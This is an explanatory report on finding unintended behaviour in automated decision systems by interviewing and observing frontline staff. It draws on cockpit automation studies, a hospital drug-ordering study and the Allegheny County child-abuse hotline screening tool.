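# Interviewing and observing frontline staff to find unintended behaviour in automated decision systems

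## What staff can see that performance figures do not

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or gives staff a score or recommendation for it. Some apply rules that people wrote, and others apply a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices all use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives where judges have a risk assessment tool for pretrial decisions.

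Frontline staff are the people who enter data into a system, receive its output or act on that output in individual cases, such as a nurse who answers an alert or a caseworker who reads a risk score before a home visit. They work with the system one case at a time, and some come to notice regular patterns in its behaviour that nobody designed and that the organisation's statistics do not show. Interviewing these staff and observing their work can reveal what they have noticed. Their accounts are evidence that needs testing, because they may be right, partly right or wrong.

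### From an aim to a decision

A system's designed objective is what its makers built it to achieve, as stated in its policy, specification and technical documents. For a bail tool, the objective might be to detain only the defendants at greatest risk of missing court or committing another crime. Developers can't look up that risk, so they choose an outcome recorded for past defendants, such as whether they missed a court date or went back to jail, and train a model to predict it. This outcome, called the prediction target, stands in for the designed objective. The model turns the facts about a new defendant into a score, which the judge considers along with the rest of the file before deciding.

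Rule-based systems have no prediction target, but somebody still has to translate policy into code. For example, they might turn "support people whose earnings are low and irregular" into a line that compares last month's income with a fixed limit.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe a well-known American case in which a model picked patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, which stood in for need. Black patients often incur considerably lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicts cost very well can still put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. Such gaps between what people meant a model to predict and what it does predict are often considerable in practice, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use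 of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022).

Problems can also arise after the system produces a score. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. They also cite a Wisconsin system for predicting school dropout that seems to have had little or no effect on students.

### What counts as unintended behaviour

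Unintended behaviour here means a regular pattern in a system's outputs or effects that its designed objective does not require.

Unintended behaviour differs from ordinary error in being regular. Any system that predicts will make some unrelated errors, but a cluster of errors among people who hold two part-time jobs, for example, needs an explanation.

Defining unintended behaviour against the system's designed objective separates it from a policy that staff dislike. A system that cuts a payment because the law requires it is working as designed, and a caseworker who finds the cut cruel is objecting to the law. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example from a South Korean minibus service, where software pools several passengers into one vehicle and keeps changing the route. Passengers resent the detours and take their frustration out on the driver,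 but the operator wanted the detours because the software optimises the trip for the whole group.

Staff surprise alone is not a reliable sign of unintended behaviour. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) explains that safety researchers use the term "automation surprise" for a system that behaves differently than workers expect. The workers' expectation may be wrong, however, and after a few years staff may stop being surprised by a pattern that was never part of any policy. Some objectives are also so vaguely written that two careful readers would disagree about whether a pattern falls within them.

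### Four performance metrics and their blind spots

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's output matches the recorded outcome. As Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, it gives a false alarm and a missed case the same weight. Few real decisions treat the two errors equally. Accuracy can also be high when a system fails at what people want it to do. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Accuracy was 0.87, but sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model flagged, was 0.47. Accuracy was still high because most of the images showed no enlarged heart, and the model was usually right about those.

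An average can also hide poor performance on small groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of cases within the data, and report performance differences of up to 20% on subsets that matter to patients. The usual remedy is to break the results down by sex, age or whatever else the records contain. When Bissoto and colleagues did so, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups. They then had an algorithm sort the images into 15 groups by similarity, without using those labels, and accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. One of the 15 groups had above-average accuracy, at 0.91, but a sensitivity of only 0.15. The researchers could not tell from the records what the images in several groups had in common, and they suggest that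 specialists in the field continue the analysis.

Suppose a benefits system makes 12,000 decisions in a year, and 600 of them concern people who share an unusual feature, such as being paid every four weeks instead of every month.

| Invented example | Decisions | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the unusual feature | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| All other cases | 11,400 | 10% | 1,140 |
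| Total | 12,000 | 11% | 1,320 |

If the system had treated the 600 like everyone else, the overall error rate would have been 10%. The problem triples the risk of a wrong decision for those 600 people but raises the overall rate by only one percentage point, which a manager could easily attribute to a change in the caseload. If the database has no field for how often people are paid, no breakdown of the figures will reveal the problem either.

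Many developers report the area under the curve instead of accuracy. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an area under the curve of 0.91. Doctors using this model often set a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. If someone divided every probability by 100, no woman would reach that threshold, but the area under the curve would still be 0.91 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

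Van Calster and colleagues still want the figure reported, but they say that no value of it makes a model useful. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further and dismisses the rates behind the curve as irrelevant to the choice of treatment. This dispute hardly matters for finding unintended behaviour, because large groups dominate the figure just as they dominate accuracy.

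The override rate is the share of outputs that staff replace with their own decision, and it does not measure how often they were right to do so. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that hospital software gives to prescribers. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts at nearly the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney-related ones.

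A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because staff may agree with the system, defer to it, or lack the time to challenge it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations interpret correction rates alongside a qualitative review of cases.

A low and steady complaint rate is weak evidence that a system is working well, because complaints depend on people knowing that something went wrong, knowing where to complain and daring to do it. *Just AI Governance* lists ignorance of the procedure and fear of disadvantage as reasons why people stay silent. When 201 organisations assessed their own complaint handling for the NSW Ombudsman in mid-2025, they appeared to offer fewer ways of learning about it than in 2018. A rise in complaints still deserves attention, since it can be a warning. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints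 a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023) reports that social security complaints to Australia's Ombudsman almost doubled in late 2016, after the government brought in Robodebt, an automated scheme for raising welfare debts.

All four metrics also depend on recorded outcomes. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the bail tool was right about that defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases that received a particular decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the medical version, in which only the patients a doctor chose to test have a confirmed diagnosis, and accuracy measured on them can be misleading about the rest.

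Other effects do not appear in the log. The minibus drivers whom Sohn and colleagues interviewed apologised for delays, invented explanations for detours and, in one case, sped to make up lost time. The log might show that a driver left the route, but not why. Records of the work itself may also be wrong. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), nearly all the warehouse workers interviewed said the tracking system often failed to reflect what they had done, for example because scanners suddenly logged them out.

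### Where staff are well placed, and where they are not

Staff see many cases, and they see the person as well as the file. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) use the term "hidden predictors" for cues that practitioners rely on and the model lacks. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States about three decision tools. One practitioner listed such cues: whether there is food in the fridge, whether the carpet is sticky, and how quickly a parent talks.

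Staff also see what happens after the tool flags a case. Another of Snow's practitioners went to a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died, which showed how out of date the tool's data could be.

Staff cannot see how the system works internally. When asked how her tool produced a risk score, one practitioner told Snow, "I have no clue". Others assumed that their tools could not use qualitative information, although both machine-learning tools in the study used case notes. Staff may therefore describe an odd result correctly but be wrong about its cause.

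Each person also sees only a slice of the caseload, so what interviews reveal depends greatly on who is interviewed. Suppose 40 caseworkers in the invented benefits office share the 12,000 decisions equally. Each handles 300 a year, of which about 15 concern people paid every four weeks. Four or five of those 15 will be wrong, where ordinary error would give one or two, and the caseworker will also see about 28 wrong decisions of other kinds. A sharp caseworker might notice the difference, but most would not, and a difference that small needs a statistical test before anyone relies on it. If the office instead sends all 600 four-weekly cases to one team, that team sees 180 wrong decisions and would find them hard to miss.

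Memory also distorts staff's picture of a system, because their sense of how often it fails depends partly on the worst failure they remember. Snow gave her interviewees a scenario in which the tool rated a boy as low risk, and told them that a nearly identical case had ended badly the week before. Several said they would now be more cautious. She attributes this to the influence of a vivid recent case, though she acknowledges that some may have been learning sensibly from experience.

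### Ways of asking and watching

A semi-structured interview has set questions but lets the interviewer follow up on the answers. Sohn and colleagues interviewed each of 16 drivers for 40 to 60 minutes, starting with daily routines and then following the driver's concerns. The method brings out examples, reasons and events from months ago that no observer could have witnessed. It cannot establish that things happened as told, how often they happened, or even what the speaker does at work. For example, one of Snow's practitioners said that five warning flags on a family, or none, would not guide her decision, but later in the same interview, when given a scenario with five flags, she said she would investigate at once.

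Contextual inquiry closes some of that gap. The researcher sits with staff as they do their real work and asks about it on the spot, such as why they changed a field or skipped a screen. People often leave such things out of an interview because they no longer notice doing them. However, observation can easily miss rare problems. An observer who watches 20 decisions in the invented office will see, on average, one about a person paid every four weeks, and the system will probably get that case right. People may also work more carefully when a stranger is watching.

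In shadowing, the researcher follows one member of staff through a shift and mostly keeps quiet. This suits problems that arise between people rather than at any one screen. Reinmund and colleagues cite a hospital where clinicians rarely received computer-prepared medical histories because overworked nurses could not print and deliver them. A silent observer can trace such a failure from desk to desk but has to guess at people's reasons, and one person's shift may not be typical.

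In a focus group, one person's odd case can remind another of a similar one, and within an hour the group can find a pattern that no single caseworker has seen enough cases to notice. However, the participants influence one another, so eight people agreeing with a story does not amount to eight independent observations, particularly if the team leader told it. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related point about experts' decisions, which may be consistent because the experts share mistaken beliefs or biases.

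Researchers often combine observation with interviews. Reinmund and colleagues did over 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews at an English organisation that was introducing a model to help prevent falls among older people. They saw people there use the model's list of influential factors to decide which services to recommend. The factors on the list helped the model predict a fall, but they were not ones that a service could change.

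## Airline cockpits and hospital drug ordering: two early models

In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced many of the dials and software took over much of the flying. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on a three-year study of crews flying one such aircraft, the Boeing 757, at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Wiener wrote in a later conference paper, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, that the equipment worked "as advertised", so reliability was not the trouble.

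Wiener also asked pilots to rate statements about the automation. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. He wrote that pilots in glass cockpits most often asked three questions: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Interviewers can still ask staff versions of these questions.

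Ratings like these show that surprises are common, but not which behaviour surprised a pilot or what led up to it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, set out to collect those details.

### Collecting surprises from pilots

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) concentrated on the flight management system, the computer that can steer the aircraft along a planned route. Pilots can type in a series of target altitudes and speeds for it to follow. When they need to react quickly, they can instead dial a single target, such as a heading or a rate of climb, into a panel. Each way of controlling the flight is called a mode. Pilots choose modes, but the system also changes mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches a safety limit.

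The researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. They repeated Wiener's two statements, then asked the pilots to describe in detail as many surprises as they could remember, along with any modes they did not understand. 135 pilots replied.

About two thirds of the pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them. The figure was 72% among those who had never flown a glass cockpit before and 42% among the 19 who had. Of all the pilots, 45% agreed that they did not understand some modes and features. Sarter and Woods say that these ratings basically replicate Wiener's, although 45% is more than double his 20%. His figure covers only pilots with over a year on the aircraft, which may explain part of the difference.

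The response rate was 15%, and pilots with something to report may have been more likely to reply, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for the whole airline. This matters less for the written descriptions, because one accurate account is enough to show that a behaviour exists.

Sarter and Woods sorted the descriptions by theme. The largest group concerned vertical navigation, the modes that manage climbs and descents along the planned route. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 54 reports concerned data entries the system rejected, and 28 concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. The researchers left out any surprise that only one pilot had reported. This kept the list manageable, but the rule is risky for anyone looking for rare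 problems, because a rare problem may produce only one report.

The researchers also watched 10 crews learning to fly the 737-300, over 15 three-hour simulator sessions. The instructor sometimes stopped the simulation to ask questions, and the crews' answers showed whether they understood the system or were following memorised steps. The pilots learned the standard tasks fairly quickly, but in the later sessions they had the same kinds of difficulty that the experienced pilots had described in the survey.

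### Testing what the pilots had described

For their next study, Sarter and Woods built the reported problems into a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300 and six near the end of their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer noted what each pilot did, and during quiet stretches the pilots answered questions about what the system would do next.

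One test followed up a survey complaint. Six pilots had reported that they could not get out of approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway, when they needed to. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn left. The pilots selected the modes for both, but neither engaged, and they eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

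Pilots could leave approach mode in three ways. Only three of the 20 pilots in the simulator could name them all, and seven could name none. Others suggested methods that would not have worked, such as pressing the approach button again or selecting a different mode. The original complaint was therefore partly right, because the methods that many pilots would try first did fail, although others worked.

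Another test revealed a gap in pilots' knowledge that a survey could easily have missed. Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles drive the engines towards takeoff thrust, so if the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttles, the levers can move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised their mistake and two suggested holding the levers back by hand.

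A pilot who has never abandoned a takeoff at that speed hasn't seen this behaviour, so can't report it as a surprise. Interviews about past events have the same limit in any workplace. Questions about imagined cases can cover behaviour that staff haven't encountered, provided the interviewer knows how the system would respond.

### One surprise, step by step

Most of the 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes concerned a switch from "vertical speed" mode to "level change" mode. In a climb, it happens like this:

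1. The pilot selects vertical speed mode and dials in a rate of climb.
2. The autopilot adjusts the angle of the nose to hold that rate.
3. If the rate is too steep for the available engine power, the aircraft slows down.
4. Once the airspeed falls outside its target range, the system switches to level change mode, which gives up the chosen rate of climb in order to keep a safe airspeed.
5. The rate of climb changes sharply, although neither pilot has touched the controls.

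A label on one of the cockpit displays changes to show the new mode. A pilot who misses the change sees only that the aircraft is no longer climbing as instructed. When Sarter and Woods asked about this situation in the simulator study, five of the 14 experienced pilots and all six trainees could not say what the system would do.

The switch is an example of an automation surprise. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually notice such a mismatch when the aircraft moves unexpectedly, not when the display changes. Similarly, the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research indicating that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one.

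In the late 1990s the same two researchers studied a newer aircraft, the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority to act by itself. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises, then ran a full simulator study, and found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred.

Some surprises may fade as pilots gain experience. Wiener (1999), in *Transition to Glass*, surveyed pilots on their first day of training for an advanced aircraft, three or four months after the training, and after about a year of flying it. Confusion that disappears by the last survey probably came from inexperience, while a surprise that pilots still report after a year needs another explanation.

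### What a surprise proves

The system is designed to switch to level change mode to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. A pilot who says that the aircraft stopped holding the climb rate "for no reason" has correctly reported the change but is mistaken about why it happened.

A surprise therefore shows that the system did not behave as the user expected, but it does not show which was at fault. Several other surprises in the survey had different causes.

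In one incident, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the computer, so it kept working from the old one. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path.

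The rejected data entries had more to do with how the software was managed. The airline's aircraft ran three slightly different versions, and an entry in the right format for one could be wrong for another. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not help pilots find the correct format. Pilots often encountered the problem under time pressure, and it sometimes contributed to an aircraft breaching its assigned altitude.

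A third example is harder to classify. Some pilots lowered the cruising speed on one page of the computer and assumed that the change would carry over to the descent page. It did not, so the aircraft sped up when the descent began. The software worked as specified, in that it used the speed stored on the descent page. But speeding up then does not seem to have served the flight the pilots had planned, and they suggested that the pages should share such data. Of these examples, this comes closest to unintended behaviour, because the specification itself may have fallen short of the system's purpose.

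According to Woods and Sarter, designers often responded to evidence of such problems by saying that the system "performed as designed" or that the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter think surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the crew has an incomplete picture of how it works, and the displays give little warning of what it will do. They reject the choice between human error and too much automation as explanations. Someone redesigning a cockpit can work on all three conditions, but someone investigating a particular surprise still has to find out whether the behaviour was intended, because training pilots would do little to fix a faulty specification.

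Woods and Sarter also explain why the accident record revealed so little of this. Pilots usually caught the problem in time, and airlines wrote procedures and warnings to steer crews away from awkward features, so the system's weaknesses rarely led to accidents. Reports to the national aviation safety system did not make up for this, because they covered only incidents serious enough to threaten safety.

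### A hospital study that began with stress

About a decade after the first cockpit studies, a team led by the sociologist Ross Koppel found a similar blind spot in a hospital. Doctors there ordered drugs through a computerised order entry system, choosing the patient, drug and dose on screen and sending the order to the pharmacy. The software also applied its own rules, such as cancelling a patient's existing drug orders when the patient had surgery. Earlier studies had credited such systems with reducing medication errors by 17% to 81%.

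*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of one such system at a 750-bed teaching hospital from 2002 to 2004. The researchers had not set out to find fault with the system. Koppel began with 14 open-ended interviews about stress and the causes of prescribing errors, and the house staff, the doctors in training who enter most of the orders, brought up the software themselves.

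To follow that lead, the team held five focus groups with house staff and interviewed senior doctors, nurses and the heads of pharmacy and technology, which brought the total to 32 individual interviews. Koppel also shadowed four house staff, three senior doctors and nine nurses, and watched three pharmacists review orders. The team used the interviews to shape the focus group questions, and the focus groups to help decide what to look for on the wards.

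This work identified 22 ways in which the system made a medication error more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered across screens or across computer systems that did not communicate. The other 12 arose because the software's rules did not fit the way people worked. For example, a team might decide in the evening that a patient should have a drug at 7 a.m. "tomorrow". If a junior doctor typed "tomorrow" after midnight, the software scheduled the drug for the next calendar day, and the patient waited an extra 24 hours.

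Koppel and colleagues conclude that they would not have found the problem without open-ended research. They suggest that it had escaped attention for several reasons, including unreliable error reporting, medical staff's habit of working around obstacles, and a belief that any difficulty must come from poor training. Some of the hospital's records were also inaccurate. Nurses said that up to 60% of drug doses were recorded some time after patients received them, often at the end of the shift. Doctors who needed the true time of a dose went and asked the nurse.

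### Two of the 22 risks

Doctors who did not often prescribe a drug checked the ordering screen for the normal dose. The screen listed the unit sizes that the pharmacy had chosen to stock based on purchasing and storage needs. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 milligrams, the pharmacy might keep only 10-milligram units, since staff could combine them. The screen would then show 10 milligrams, and some doctors ordered that amount, believing it to be the smallest effective dose.

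The list accurately recorded the pharmacy's stock, so an audit comparing the screen with the shelves would have found no error. It became a hazard only when doctors used it as medical guidance, which nobody had intended.

The second risk was that a patient could stop receiving an antibiotic because its approval had lapsed without the doctor noticing. To discourage unnecessary use, the hospital required an infection specialist or a specialist pharmacist to approve antibiotics, generally for three days at a time. On the second day, a sticker on the patient's paper chart reminded the doctor to ask for an extension. But doctors ordered drugs mainly from the electronic chart, which showed no reminder.

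Some of these gaps went on indefinitely because colleagues who saw that the antibiotic had stopped could not tell whether this was intentional. The approval rule, the sticker and the electronic chart each made sense separately, and the fault appeared only when someone followed a patient's treatment across all three.

### From finding the risks to estimating how often staff met them

The team wrote a questionnaire to estimate how often these things happened. It had 71 questions, 10 of them about the ordering system, and 261 house staff completed it. They made up 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs through the system, a much higher response rate than the cockpit survey's. The table gives some of the results Koppel and colleagues reported.

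| What doctors reported for the past three months | At least once | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Used the screen to find the range of doses | 82% | 41% |
| Saw a gap in antibiotic treatment because of late reapproval | 83% | 40% |
| Cancelled a drug hours late because of scattered displays | 51% | 22% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
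| Had difficulty specifying a drug or ordering one not on the hospital's list | 92% | 55% |

The team could write a survey question about antibiotic stickers only after someone had mentioned them in an interview. The survey then made the stickers harder to dismiss as one doctor's experience. Some of the 22 risks did not suit a question that doctors could answer reliably, and the team reports survey results for only 10.

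The percentages show the share of doctors who had met a problem, not the share of orders that went wrong. If eight doctors on a ward notice the same missed antibiotic, the survey counts all eight. The paper's abstract is also a little imprecise. It states that three quarters of the doctors had observed each risk, but the detailed results range from 51% to 92%.

Doctors reported frequent delays because the system was down, and the team was able to check this claim with the manager responsible for the system, who confirmed the doctors' estimates. The system commonly crashed two or three times a week, for at least 15 minutes each time.

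### Risks and measured errors

The study relied on reported risks and did not measure how many patients received the wrong drug or came to harm. A doctor who takes a dose from the stock list may still order the right amount, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong order.

Koppel and colleagues largely accept this. They say that people described actual errors in the interviews and focus groups, but the survey covers the features of an error-prone system, not the errors themselves. They note that the hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. They acknowledge that many errors occurred with paper prescriptions and that their study cannot show which method was safer.

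This is a fair answer, so the study does not contradict the earlier research. A system can prevent many errors caused by bad handwriting while creating new ones, and a fall in the total number of errors would not reveal the new ones. But nobody could use the 22 risks to decide whether a hospital should go back to paper.

Later research on safety warnings shows why separate evidence is needed that a risky habit causes harm. Some doctors in Koppel's study ignored allergy warnings, partly because these appeared only after they had placed the order, and relied on pharmacists to catch any problem. But in the study by Nanji and colleagues described earlier, reviewers approved of most allergy overrides and few kidney-related ones. From interviews alone, both kinds of override might have sounded equally worrying.

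Other critics questioned how far the findings applied. American Medical News (2005) reports their complaint that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at a single hospital, which had since stopped using it. The US agency that funded the research also warned, in AHRQ's *Patient Safety/Quality*, that results from one hospital and one product might not carry over easily to the rest of the industry. Koppel and colleagues had already addressed some of this criticism in their paper. They conceded that some of the risks may not be general, but added that the product had at times held as much as 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think it worse than its competitors.

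The critics were right that a hospital with different software could not assume it had the same 22 problems. This limitation matters less to a hospital that wants to examine its own system, because it can repeat the method and list its own problems.

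## The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County: a score that predicts something else

The hospital ordering system applied rules that people had written, but staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work with a statistical model. Much of their disagreement with it is about the outcome it predicts.

The county introduced the model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. A second version followed in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The tool appears to still be in use. In August 2026 the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense and added that the county had advised other places on building similar tools.

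### From a phone call to a score

Teachers, relatives and others phone the hotline when they think a child may be at risk. If a caller alleges physical or sexual abuse, the county has to investigate, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in its summary of an evaluation of the tool. Other reports, such as those about neglect, leave the county a choice. Staff "screen in" a report when they send it for investigation and "screen out" a report when they dismiss it. The tool is meant to help with these discretionary decisions, which go through four steps:

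1. A call screener takes the call, records the allegations and looks up the family in the county's databases.
2. The screener runs the tool, which displays a number from 1 to 20.
3. The screener recommends screening the report in or out.
4. A supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

The tool draws on hundreds of data items about the people named in the report, including past contact with child welfare, criminal records and mental health treatment. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* how the first version turned these into a score. One model estimated the probability that someone would report the child again, and another the probability that the child would be placed outside the home. The software sorted each probability into one of 20 bands and displayed the highest band any child on the report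 had reached on either model. If a child scored 15 for a new report and 17 for placement, and no other child scored higher, the screener saw 17.

In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) list changes to the predicted outcomes among the main differences in the tool's second version. By 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was describing the prediction as the probability of safety problems serious enough for a judge to order the child's removal from home within two years.

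A placement score of 18 or more makes the report a "mandatory screen-in". The name is misleading because a supervisor can still screen the report out through an override procedure.

The county's first outside evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), relied on performance metrics. It measured how often an investigation led to further action, and how often children went two months without another report after staff screened one out. These metrics don't show how screeners use the score.

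### Two visits to the hotline

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline twice within two weeks, when the tool had been in use for about five years. They spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

For the contextual inquiry, the researchers watched screeners take calls, search databases, write reports and run the tool. They asked no questions during calls, but had the screeners think aloud while deciding and asked them more questions afterwards. All nine screeners took part, but only seven of the 32 calls the researchers observed led to a recommendation using the tool. The researchers saw more decisions in less time with supervisors, two of whom made 14 in an hour and a half.

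The researchers then interviewed all 13 people separately, for about 47 minutes on average. They asked about each person's background, checked their own understanding of what they had just observed, and then asked what the person thought of the tool, whether it was fair and how to improve it. After the first visit, they added questions on three subjects that kept coming up: how staff learned what the tool does, how they discussed its scores with one another, and whether they thought it had changed the number of investigations. Three screeners answered only the original questions.

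Two or three researchers labelled the passages in each person's transcript and notes, and at least one of them had observed or interviewed that person. This produced 1,529 different labels, which the team grouped into 380 themes, then 71, then 14 and finally four. These final themes were information the model lacks, staff's beliefs about the tool, pressure from the organisation, and the difference between what the tool predicts and what staff decide.

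With 13 people and 21 observed decisions, the study can show that something happens at this hotline but not how often.

### Removal within two years, or danger today

On another version of its web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists improving child safety as the tool's only goal, but the tool predicts removal from home.

Call screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they looked for evidence of immediate danger. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school. The tool may produce a high score because of other records about the teenager, but the supervisor did not think truancy put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk.

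The score and the supervisor could both be right. Teenagers with similar records may be more likely than most to enter foster care within two years, while this one is in no danger today. The prediction would count as a success in an accuracy figure if a judge later removed the teenager from home, even if an investigation now would have achieved nothing.

The designers chose the two-year period because they wanted staff to consider risks that a single phone call might not reveal. Some staff disagreed with the policy of screening on long-term risk at all. Others were willing to consider it but didn't know how to combine a two-year forecast with the decision they had to make that day. Their difficulty is harder to dismiss, because the tool was supposed to complement their judgement.

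One screener had a more serious objection to removal as the prediction target. Only the agency can remove children, so a family's chance of losing a child rises once the agency is involved. A model trained on removals may therefore partly predict which families the agency will watch closely. The same screener recalled hearing that the tool would identify families the agency might otherwise miss, but found that it kept flagging families the agency had already investigated many times. If this is generally true, the tool is falling short of its stated purpose. The county could check by counting how many high-scoring families it had recently investigated.

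### Facts that never reach the model

Staff gave several examples of information that changed their decision but not the score. In one case the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the tool. In another case the score was low, but the caller had made worrying allegations about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no data on the visit, and staff screened the report in.

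A call screener cannot type such facts into the tool. Since 2018 the tool has used the allegations, but only as broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict".

Several staff also described "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute repeatedly report each other. Past reports raise the score, so one screener expected such a family to eventually score high enough for investigation, whatever the latest caller had alleged. During the observations, a few screeners handled reports they believed had high scores for this reason.

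This is a good candidate for unintended behaviour. It is regular, and keeping children safe does not require a higher score just because two parents are feuding. The screeners were also right that the model gives weight to past reports, but they could not know how these families fare later. If their children enter foster care as often as other children with the same score, the prediction is sound even though the individual reports are malicious. To test that, someone would have to identify the retaliation cases, probably by reading the screeners' notes.

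### Pressure to agree

Staff knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Nobody had told them of a limit, but they believed there was an unspoken one and that they had exceeded it in some months. Some said they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgement to avoid being accused of ignoring the tool.

The override procedure discouraged them further. A supervisor has to write an explanation for each override, partly so that the tool's managers can learn about possible errors. Staff said they rarely received a useful reply, and that the replies they did get tended to explain why the score had been right. Some had stopped sending comments.

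The override rate at this hotline therefore probably understates how often staff disagree with the tool. Staff also believed they went against the score less often than they used to, partly because they no longer expected their comments to improve the tool.

Staff did not always notice when the score influenced them. One screener said it had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher was watching, the same screener changed a recommendation from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, even though the score was below the level that makes screening in mandatory.

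### What staff thought moved the score

The county publishes detailed documents about the model but told its own staff little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff worked out how the model behaved by betting on what a score would be, discussing surprising scores across the office, and sometimes running the tool with and without a particular family member to compare the results.

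Kawakami and colleagues checked the resulting beliefs against the published documents.

| What staff believed | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Doubtful: broad categories of allegation have counted since 2018 |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly right: juvenile probation and substance abuse records raise it, records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly, and welfare records have not counted since November 2018 |
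| More people on the report means a higher score | Partly right: more parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raise it, but more children lower it |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |

The belief about welfare records was out of date, since the earlier version of the tool did use them. Staff who learn a system by experience may not notice when its developers change it, so an interviewer should ask staff when they last saw the behaviour they describe.

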